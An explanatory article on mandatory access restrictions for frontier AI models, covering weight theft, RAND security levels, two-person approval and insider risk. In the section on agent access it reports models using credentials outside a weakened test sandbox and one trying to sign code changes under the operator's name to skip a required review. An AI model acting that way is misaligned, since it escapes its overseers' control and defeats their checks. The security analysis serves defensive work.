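# Mandatory access restrictions on powerful AI models held by companies and laboratories

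## What is restricted, who holds it, and what makes a restriction mandatory

Mandatory access restrictions on AI models are rules that limit who may copy, run or use a powerful model, and that the people bound by them cannot waive. They matter most for the few models that can find and exploit software flaws or help with dangerous biology. Anthropic, a US AI company, keeps one such model, Claude Mythos 5.2, out of general release. In Anthropic's own test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Who has access matters because the same ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

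Any organisation that holds a powerful AI model relies to some extent on the attention, judgment and good intent of each person who can access it. The organisation can also restrict access to limit the damage that one careless or malicious person can do. The question is how much each person's care and honesty still matter once those restrictions are in force.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

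A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

One reason to guard a model's weights before anything else is that a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on the subject, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also avoids the data collection and the research. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or under five dollars for some 750,000 words. The thief would also need the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The prices are from 2024, but training costs so much more than running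 the model that the argument hardly depends on the exact figures.

Stealing a model's weights means copying them to a machine the holder does not control, where the holder has no account to close and no log to read. Most of a commercial model's safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers, so they are not copied with the weights. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the copy keeps that training. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says users could probably remove safeguards easily by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. A court can punish the thief and order deletion, but it cannot establish that no other copy exists.

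RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Some developers also publish weights on purpose. In RAND's view, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A restriction on weights therefore has to prevent the first copy from getting out.

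Weights are easier to guard in one respect, their size. An engineer could memorize an architecture but not a file that runs to terabytes. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the file, because they can send the model questions through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. RAND includes such copy-resistant interfaces in its five-level scale of protection for weights.

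### Four kinds of access

"Access to the model" can mean at least four things, and a control that works for one of them may do nothing for another.

Copying a model's weights risks permanent loss, so the control has to prevent copying or make it very hard for one person to do alone. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

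**Running the model without safeguards** does not require access to the weight file. The main safeguard is the safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited material. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the version open to all users. Securing the weights would not stop a Mythos customer with bad intentions, because that customer uses the model through the company's service. It helps to check applicants beforehand, keep records of what they do and be able to cut them off. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals looser safeguards, lets the company narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The company cannot withdraw access from someone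 who has stolen the weights. "Without safeguards" is also a matter of degree, because the program prohibits some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, even for its most trusted users.

**Using the model with safeguards.** A model open to the public has too many users to vet in any depth, so the control has to act on each request. According to Help Net Security, if somebody asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the classifier blocks the request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Classifiers stop some legitimate work, though in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. They also let some bad requests through. In 2025, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past the safeguards. That exercise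 and other testing found a small number that might have worked.

**Letting the model act as an agent.** An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools and credentials such as passwords and access keys. Vetting users and classifying requests do not fully address the risk, because the user may mean well and no single request need look dangerous. The risk depends on how much the agent can reach. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to cut a program off from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, a large drop but still more than 50 scenarios. These rates do not carry over directly to ordinary work, because Anthropic had weakened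 the sandbox and the newer model's output more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a separate case, taken from the company's own documentation, in which Mythos-class software tried to record its code changes under the human operator's name. This would have avoided a required second review. A sound control would give the agent no means of signing as anyone else.

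### The holder is an institution

The holder is the company, laboratory or agency that has the weights or controls the service through which people use the model. A model can have more than one holder. For example, customers can also reach Mythos through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A careful company differs from a careful person in three ways, only one of which counts against the company.

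Many people act for an institution, and for some kinds of harm a single lapse by one of them is enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious lapse per year. The chance that at least one of them lapses within the year is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Hiring careful people lowers each person's chance of a lapse, but the chance of at least one lapse rises as more people get access.

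Unlike a single person, an institution can divide a task so that nobody can complete it alone. It can also write rules for itself and appoint somebody else to enforce them, while a person who wants to break a resolution is also the one who has to enforce it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that once AI can do the work of top research teams, developers should have controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around the internal rules on use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, however, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

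### Law, contract and company policy

A mandatory restriction is a limit on access that the person bound by it may not waive. Whether someone else may waive it depends on where the restriction comes from.

If a restriction comes from law, only the state can lift it, through the legislature, agency or court that has the authority. On 1 July 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that two Anthropic models had returned after US export controls. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but it could not exempt itself from the controls.

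A contract works differently, because the party owed a duty can waive it. For example, an organisation in the second tier of Anthropic's verification program may have up to 75 approved users. The customer needs Anthropic's agreement to raise that limit, and Anthropic can agree to any number. The people a misused model would harm are usually not parties to the contract, so two companies can relax a restriction without anyone else agreeing or knowing.

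Of the three, company policy binds the company least, though it can still bind its staff quite strictly. An engineer who needs a second approval before accessing the weights has no say in that rule, but the board does. Anthropic calls its scaling policy a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate oversight trust. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the edits were trivial, but the February 2026 rewrite changed what the company had committed to do. Before it, Anthropic had committed to bringing the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since then, it has kept its own plans separate from the more ambitious measures it wants for the industry as a whole. Anthropic publishes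 each new version with a log of the changes, so outsiders can see when a rule has changed, though they have no vote on it.

The same restriction can be mandatory for a company's engineers but optional for its board. Most existing restrictions are like this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

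### When the computer enforces the rule

In computer security, the term "mandatory access control" concerns what a system lets people do, regardless of their legal duties. Despite the similar name, it is a different idea from the mandatory access restrictions discussed here.

The opposite of mandatory access control is discretionary access control, which most people know from shared documents. The owner of a file decides who can open it, and the people who get access may be able to pass it on. They may also be able to change the file's security settings, according to *discretionary access control (DAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the policy and the system applies it to everyone. A user who can read a file cannot give a colleague access, relabel the file or change the rules. NIST's *mandatory access control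 (MAC)* gives the example of military secrecy, where the owner of some data does not decide who holds a top-secret clearance and cannot downgrade the data from top secret to secret.

A restriction can be mandatory in one of the two senses without being mandatory in the other. A laboratory may forbid its staff to copy weights onto a laptop while its file permissions allow it, so compliance with a real duty still depends on individual care. Another laboratory may lock its weights down with strict software though no law, contract or written policy requires it, and may then unlock them the next morning. Anthropic's verification program combines enforced limits with requirements that rely on the customer's word. If a customer on the company's developer platform exceeds its limit on approved users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down, so enforcement doesn't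 depend on anyone's conscientiousness. The program's upper tiers also require background checks, but the customer only attests that it has them in place.

Restrictions enforced by software rely less on individual care, but they do not remove the need for it. NIST's definition allows an organisation to name "trusted subjects", who are exempt from some or all of the constraints. Somebody also has to install the system, repair it and write its policy. Security still depends fully on the care these people take, so the practical aim is to keep their number and powers small.

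Security engineers call that aim least privilege. NIST defines it as restricting the access of users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum their tasks require. This covers AI agents as well as people. An agent that fixes bugs in one program, for example, doesn't need access to the company's payroll. Least privilege also applies to time. Standing access is permission that remains active even when no one is using it, so a thief who takes over an account gets all of its standing access. In October 2024 Anthropic announced a plan to replace persistent high-privilege access to its weights with temporary permission limited to the minimum rights needed.

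Multi-party authorization, which requires at least two people to approve an action, covers cases where someone needs access to something sensitive. NIST's *dual authorization* entry also requires each of the two to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. Software can require a second approval, but it cannot ensure that the second person reads or understands the request. Anthropic's two-person check on its model weights makes it less likely that one hijacked account will be enough to expose them, but it does far less if the approver accepts every request.

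## The argument that rules can replace individual care

The argument for relying on rules instead of on careful people has five premises:

1. One person with access can cause grave harm, by a lapse or by malice.
2. No organisation can make care reliable enough across many people.
3. A rule can cut the number of people with access, or require two people to act together.
4. The rule holds even when the people it binds are careless.
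5. Little of the danger lies outside the rule's reach.

The claim that rules can replace individual care could mean three things. Care might become unnecessary, so it no longer matters whom the company hires. Each person might need less care, as a driver does on a road with crash barriers. Or the company might need care from fewer people, mainly those who write the rule and configure the software that enforces it. If a company removes access for 950 of its 1,000 staff, it no longer depends on those 950 being careful, but it may depend more on the other 50.

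### How much harm one person can do

A company or laboratory cannot recall model weights once they are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people running stolen weights would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push AI companies to deploy their models safely.

An insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems, so they can skip most of the work an outside attacker must do. Even a junior insider could do serious damage. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a press report that an intern sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. This is an allegation, and few details are public.

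The main objection is that there are almost no recorded cases. According to the Safety Report, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted in 2023 and 2024 involved models far weaker than Mythos. But there would also be few recorded cases if thieves hid their work well and companies kept quiet about it. Any estimate of the harm one person could do is therefore a judgment about what the newest models make possible, because nobody has observed such harm.

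If the premise is true, the company needs some kind of protection, but better training could provide it. The premise is also a reason to think individual care is still necessary, because an administrator who can switch the rule off is one person with a great deal of access.

### Whether a company can train or hire its way to enough care

If we again assume one serious lapse per thousand people per year, the chance of at least one lapse in a year among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for 1,000 people. The rate is invented, so this figure and others derived from it are only illustrative. The chance also rises over time. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan says that events that are unlikely on any one day become highly probable over time.

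Falling for phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks someone into clicking a link or giving up a password, is one kind of lapse that researchers can measure, because an employer can send its own staff fake lures. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomized experiment with ten simulated phishing campaigns and over 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The researchers concluded that the usual training offers limited value. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* says it lowered the failure rate by only 1.7%, and SC Magazine UK's *Research* says 56% of the employees clicked at least one malicious link during the trial.

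Other evidence is more favorable to training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of staff who fell for a lure dropped from 8.5% to about 4.2% over a year of continuous exercises. If training halved the rate of serious lapses too, the 63% in the example would fall to 39%, which is still far too high when the loss is irreversible. At least 35.5% of the employees in that study also fell for a lure at some point. New employees did worst, which is a problem for any company that is hiring quickly. At times when they made up less than a tenth of the workforce, they accounted for about a quarter of the successful lures.

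Hospital staff differ from engineers guarding a secret, though, and a laboratory can choose whom it hires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls most technology companies' background checks insufficient. It suggests something closer to a government security clearance, which assesses whether a person is trustworthy and whether a foreign intelligence service could exploit them. Better vetting would probably make lapses less frequent. But Sagan notes that the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, which vet people about as thoroughly as anyone, have all had serious insider cases.

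### When careful people with good intentions disagree

Vetting and training also do little about people who are honest and careful but mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take some step alone, and each will take it only if they believe it serves the common good. The unilateralist's curse is that the member with the most optimistic estimate of the step's value ends up deciding for everyone.

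Suppose several engineers could each publish a model's weights, and each would do so only if they thought it would benefit the world. Let V be the true value of publishing, and suppose it is negative. Each engineer's estimate is V plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. The chance that one engineer wrongly sees a benefit is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N engineers does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for lapses, but p can be much larger. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, p is about 16%. The chance that somebody publishes is then about 50% with four engineers and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish and their estimates are right on average.

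Bostrom and his co-authors want people in this position to hold back from acting alone, for instance by deferring to a majority vote. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." This works only if each person notices the situation and chooses to comply, which a mandatory two-person rule doesn't require. If any two of the four engineers had to agree before anything left the building, the same assumptions would bring the 50% down to about 12%. It doesn't fall further because a determined optimist can look for a second optimist, which is a reason to assign approvers instead of letting people pick their own.

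One objection from the paper itself is that the curse also works in reverse. If every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. This matters less for model weights, because a wrong refusal usually causes some delay, while a wrong release is permanent.

The other objection concerns people like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that it is not at all clear from history that more conformity would have helped, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. The first paper answers that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential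 for other reasons. At AI companies, the objection applies to some rules much more than to others. An employee who wants to expose misconduct needs documents and someone to give them to, but hardly ever needs a copy of the weights. A two-person rule would therefore hinder whistleblowers only slightly if it covered just the weights, but a lot if it covered every internal document.

The evidence on training and the curse together make it attractive to ask less of each person. But they do not suggest that care becomes unnecessary, because the people who write the rules also make mistakes and disagree.

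### Fewer people, or two at a time

RAND's framework for protecting weights prioritizes cutting the number of people with authorized access. The table shows why, using the same invented rate of one lapse per thousand people per year.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one unstopped lapse in a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people, each able to act alone | 63% |
| 50 people, each able to act alone | 4.9% |
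| 50 people, each with an assigned approver who misses nine lapses in ten | 4.4% |
| 50 people, each with an assigned approver who misses one lapse in ten | 0.5% |
| 50 people, each with an assigned approver who fails independently, one time in a thousand | 0.005% |

To cut the risk from 63% to 4.9% without removing anyone's access, the company would have to make each of the 1,000 people twenty times less likely to lapse. Neither phishing study found an improvement close to that. Cutting the list is the best support for the claim that the company needs care from fewer people. The remaining 50 still need to be careful, because each is as likely to lapse as before, but vetting them thoroughly is more affordable.

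However, a count of employees can miss part of the list. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes AI models that now have authorized access to classified documents and networks, as employees do, and could misuse it. A company that keeps 50 people on the list but gives the same access to 1,000 AI agents has not shortened the list. The formula also assumes that lapses are independent, but agents running the same model may share a fault.

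The apparent benefit of requiring a second person is even larger in the table, but it depends almost entirely on how often the approver fails when the first person has already lapsed. Hospitals have used a similar safeguard for decades, requiring two nurses to check certain drugs. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses carried out some form of it almost every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1.0%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

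When the rules left the choice to the nurses, the checks they chose to make were associated with 29% lower odds of an error. This was an observational study, and nurses who choose to check may be more careful in other ways, so the difference might come from the nurses rather than the checking. When the rules required a check, a second nurse reliably signed for it but hardly ever made an independent judgment.

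Nurses sometimes fail to double-check medication for ordinary reasons. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse asks why the whole process has to be repeated for a dose that was right on Wednesday. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk was low all got in the way. They recommend saving independent checks for higher-risk situations and allowing enough time for them.

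An AI laboratory has some advantages here. It can keep requests for the weights rare, and its software can block them until a second person approves, so nobody can skip that step on a busy day. Even a fairly inattentive approver can protect against a single hijacked account, as long as they confirm the request with the colleague whose account was used.

### Sagan's warning about adding people

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Extra guards can reduce security in three ways, and each has a counterpart in rules that require several approvals.

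The added parts may all fail from the same cause. Sagan gives the example of an extra aircraft engine, which may keep the plane flying if the others stop but can also explode and destroy them. Two approvers who log in through the same identity system have a similar weakness, because an attacker who controls that system can supply both approvals. Jones (2025), in work for NASA, lists remedies such as using different technologies, separating the parts and avoiding shared control, but warns that shared weaknesses may remain. For a laboratory, these remedies would mean having an approver on another team who uses a separate device.

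People may also relax because somebody else is watching, which Sagan calls social shirking. Machines don't have this problem, since a backup engine has no awareness that it is a backup. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, despite reviews by more than 100 people.

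Finally, people may cancel out the added safety by taking more risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, senior managers at the company that made its booster rockets first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the cold disabled both. An AI company could make the same mistake if it grants access more freely because every request now needs two approvals.

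Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted these mechanisms but objected that there was no public data on their strength. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Total effectiveness then climbs well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't provide the missing data.

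The dispute matters less for a two-person rule than it seems to. Even by Sagan's numbers, two guards together are about 84% effective, compared with 75% for one, and effectiveness falls only when a third is added. A second approver is therefore probably worth having, but there is much less reason to add a third or a fourth. Bunn also noticed that limiting the number of people with access can conflict with requiring two people for a task, because a very small group may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. A laboratory that cuts its access list too far could lose the ability to require a second approval.

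Rules that require two people are the best support for the claim that each person can be less careful. That support is conditional, because if both people take less care, they are shirking.

### What happens when people are careless, or too keen

A rule enforced by software holds even when the people under it forget it. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of research on how the brain handles mistakes, gives a reason for such rules. It treats errors as a normal part of how the brain works and concludes that engineers should design systems to tolerate them. To that extent, the people under the rule can be less careful.

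Dedicated employees, not just careless ones, get around rules that slow their work. Norman calls this the dedicated worker problem and adds it to Sagan's list. The most committed employees will prop open a locked door with a waste basket and write down long passwords that they have to change often. An access rule that makes an urgent repair wait six hours for an approver is likely to lead to similar workarounds, such as a shared login or an approver who agrees in advance. Norman thinks more training won't fix this, because the best and most motivated staff do it. A company has to make the permitted route quick enough that people will use it.

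Deliberate misuse is even harder for access rules to prevent. Leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The people who enforce the rules may also be a threat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The closest equivalent to a guard at an AI company is the administrator who grants permissions and can edit the logs. An honest administrator can do as much damage by misconfiguring a permission, because that exposes everyone under the rule, however careful they are.

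The premise that rules can replace individual care is fairly safe for ordinary carelessness among ordinary staff, but it is close to false for the people who write, configure and enforce the rules. The argument therefore supports relying on fewer people to be careful, though those people must be very careful.

### What the rule does not cover

Access rules could make individual care unnecessary only if they covered nearly all of the danger. The argument that they do is strongest for model weights, which RAND judged easier to secure than the architecture or the training data.

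A rule about which employees may read the weights doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through a software flaw. *2026 Verizon DBIR*, eSecurity Planet's summary of an annual study of data breaches, reports that attackers first got in through such flaws in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%. A short list of authorized people is therefore only part of the protection, though staff still matter, since people contributed in some way to 62% of the breaches.

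What people know is harder to restrict than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Some of these fit into a few lines of code, and an employee can reveal one in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Outsiders can also work things out for themselves. Bostrom and his co-authors recount how staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it when probably only four governments had the secret. Restricting access to the secret would not have stopped the staff, because they worked it out without that access.

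Losing a training technique is, for now, less serious than losing finished weights, because whoever learns it must still pay for computing power and data. The RAND team mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. They think a company could need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication to protect against the most capable states. Even then, the people who know the whole technique would have to keep it secret in private conversation.

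## Security levels: what it takes to protect model weights

The protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Measures that stop a hobbyist will hardly slow a foreign intelligence service, and the stronger measures that might stop one are expensive and get in the way of research. In 2024 RAND proposed a scale that matches five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to five increasingly capable types of attacker.

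### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The rest included national security officials, security specialists from industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might obtain the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Many are everyday problems such as outdated software and stolen passwords, while others involve suppliers, physical entry or pressure on staff.

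The experts rated how feasible each route was for each of the five attackers. A protective measure belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker could feasibly use the route it closes. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the three weakest attackers but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may leave all eight unguarded.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Characteristic measures |
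|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login factor, regular software updates |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, physical security keys, records of all sensitive actions, an outside review |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, caps on authorized people, two approvals for sensitive code |
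| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state | Isolated storage, data limits built into hardware, confidential computing, a delay before code changes take effect |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades | A network with no outside connection, no one working alone, devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights |

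Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely" stop most standard operations by leading states. It is more cautious about SL5, the highest level, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those states' top-priority operations.

Security measures against insiders begin at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company at SL1 or SL2 therefore relies on the good intentions of everyone who can access the weights. People disagree about who counts as an insider.

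The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. There is little public evidence to settle this, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The guidance for the upper levels is therefore closer to informed guesses, though the guidance for the lower levels is fairly solid.

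### Fewer copies and fewer people

Protecting one copy of the weights does little good if a researcher has left another on a poorly guarded server. At SL2 a company keeps the weights off laptops and either blocks stray copies or searches for them regularly. At SL3 it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot make another copy for convenience. Setting up a new data center may require a full copy, but several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

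At SL3, RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. If, for illustration, one person in a thousand had a serious lapse each year, the annual chance of at least one lapse would be about 10% among 100 people and 2% among 20. It makes sense to give the larger group more limited access, because a lapse there should do less damage.

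Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless these caps cut the number of authorized people to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. In RAND's view, better interfaces can ease the conflict by letting more people use the weights without being able to take them.

Wherever feasible, an SL3 company also enforces its policies through software instead of relying on staff to follow instructions. RAND gives the example of millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, that people mistakenly sent to Mali's .ml addresses. Reminding people to type carefully will not prevent every such mistake, but a mail system can block the messages.

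### Using the weights without reading them

At SL3, RAND suggests three ways to let staff use the weights without being able to take them away.

The most restrictive form of access is a small set of functions that the security team has checked. Users send text and get text back. Researchers who train the model further can also send it training signals, but they cannot read the weights. The checks must be thorough, because a function that reveals a little about the weights each time may reveal all of them if someone calls it often enough.

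Researchers who need more freedom can run any code inside a secure environment that limits how much data can leave in total. For the most flexible work, they can use a computer with no network connection in a closed room, where nobody may bring storage devices in or out. This relies on people being unable to carry much in their heads or on paper. It is also expensive and hard to extend to a large staff.

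These restrictions also burden safety research. Popular software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gives users full access to the weights. RAND notes that such software satisfies none of the three arrangements, so a company that wants SL3 would have to change the tools or move the work into the closed room.

### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are so large, limiting the speed of outgoing data can make theft very slow. If the weights take up one terabyte, sending them out takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, and about 3.2 years at ten kilobytes per second. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and the company would have had three years to detect the theft.

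The calculation assumes that the thief needs the whole file, which may be false. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is shortened to four bits, and that part of a model may be enough for dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size. The table applies that reduction and adds RAND's example limit for a research server.

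| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The calculation also assumes that the weights can leave only through the limited connection. Someone could still carry a disk out of the building, so the company also needs guards and locked rooms. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with at most 50 such accounts. Removing a terabyte would take 83 years through one account, but an attacker who controlled all 50 would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the weights is enough. Even one full quota comes to 12 gigabytes a year, more than the yearly total RAND gives as an example elsewhere, which is 1% of a one-terabyte model, or 10 gigabytes. A company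 therefore has to cap the total as well as each person's share.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more data, and the limit covers every connection. RAND's example is a yearly total equal to 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, this is about 1.6 kilobytes, or some 260 English words, per second. That might suit a small research group, but a service with millions of users would need many separate installations, each with another copy of the weights to guard. This helps explain why the experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

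A hardware limit depends less on individual care than the other controls do, because it slows a theft even when nobody has noticed it. However, RAND warns that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Protecting weights in use, and testing the protection

Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's administrator should be unable to read, so the company depends less on its administrators being careful. In RAND's version, the hardware creates the decryption key and never releases it. The hardware runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code can output only the model's response.

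The experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, although the versions for AI chips were not yet ready for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained two years later. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on a separate processor in the host machine. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Confidential computing also supports attestation, which matters most when the weights run on a customer's machines.

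A company also has to test its defences. At SL2 an accredited outside firm does this. At SL3 RAND calls for a well-funded, elite external team with access to the code and an employee's credentials, to test what an insider could do. At this level the company must also have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The testers examine each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if either layer does. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL4 the company also runs software inside the protected system that continually tries to escape.

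### How the scale became a checklist

RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They outlined what belonged at each level but left much of the detail to security teams. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned the middle level into 262 controls that address 31 attack vectors. The researchers adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that many organisations already use, and designed the list so that a company could implement it in stages within six to 12 months.

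If that estimate is right, a company that started when the list came out could reach SL3 by August 2027. The controls need no new inventions, so the obstacle would be willingness to pay for them. A checklist also helps outsiders ask precise questions, though it doesn't oblige anyone to comply.

SL5 is much further away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier AI companies. The draft is dated March 2026 and was published in May. It covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting. The task force's goal is that, by 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

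Thiergart and colleagues propose putting all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves" for the systems that need the weights. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so nobody can try out their own code there. A physical limit restricts outgoing data, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks or similar media. Two authorized people must always be present in the secure areas.

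Some of this may be impossible without a government. A private employer cannot investigate applicants the way an intelligence agency can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, which they consider the best private approximation of security clearances, but they leave open whether these tiers are enough. Governments also have access to stronger certified encryption equipment. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners.

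RAND has also changed its assessment of SL5. In 2024 it wrote that achieving this level was not currently possible, but in August 2026 its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed SL5 facilities that it says can be built today with proven technologies. These facilities are for inference, which means running a finished model. Training and research, which the task force's draft also covers, need much more flexible access to the weights. A government could therefore have an SL5 facility for running a finished model well before any company can develop the next model at SL5.

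### Why know-how is harder to protect

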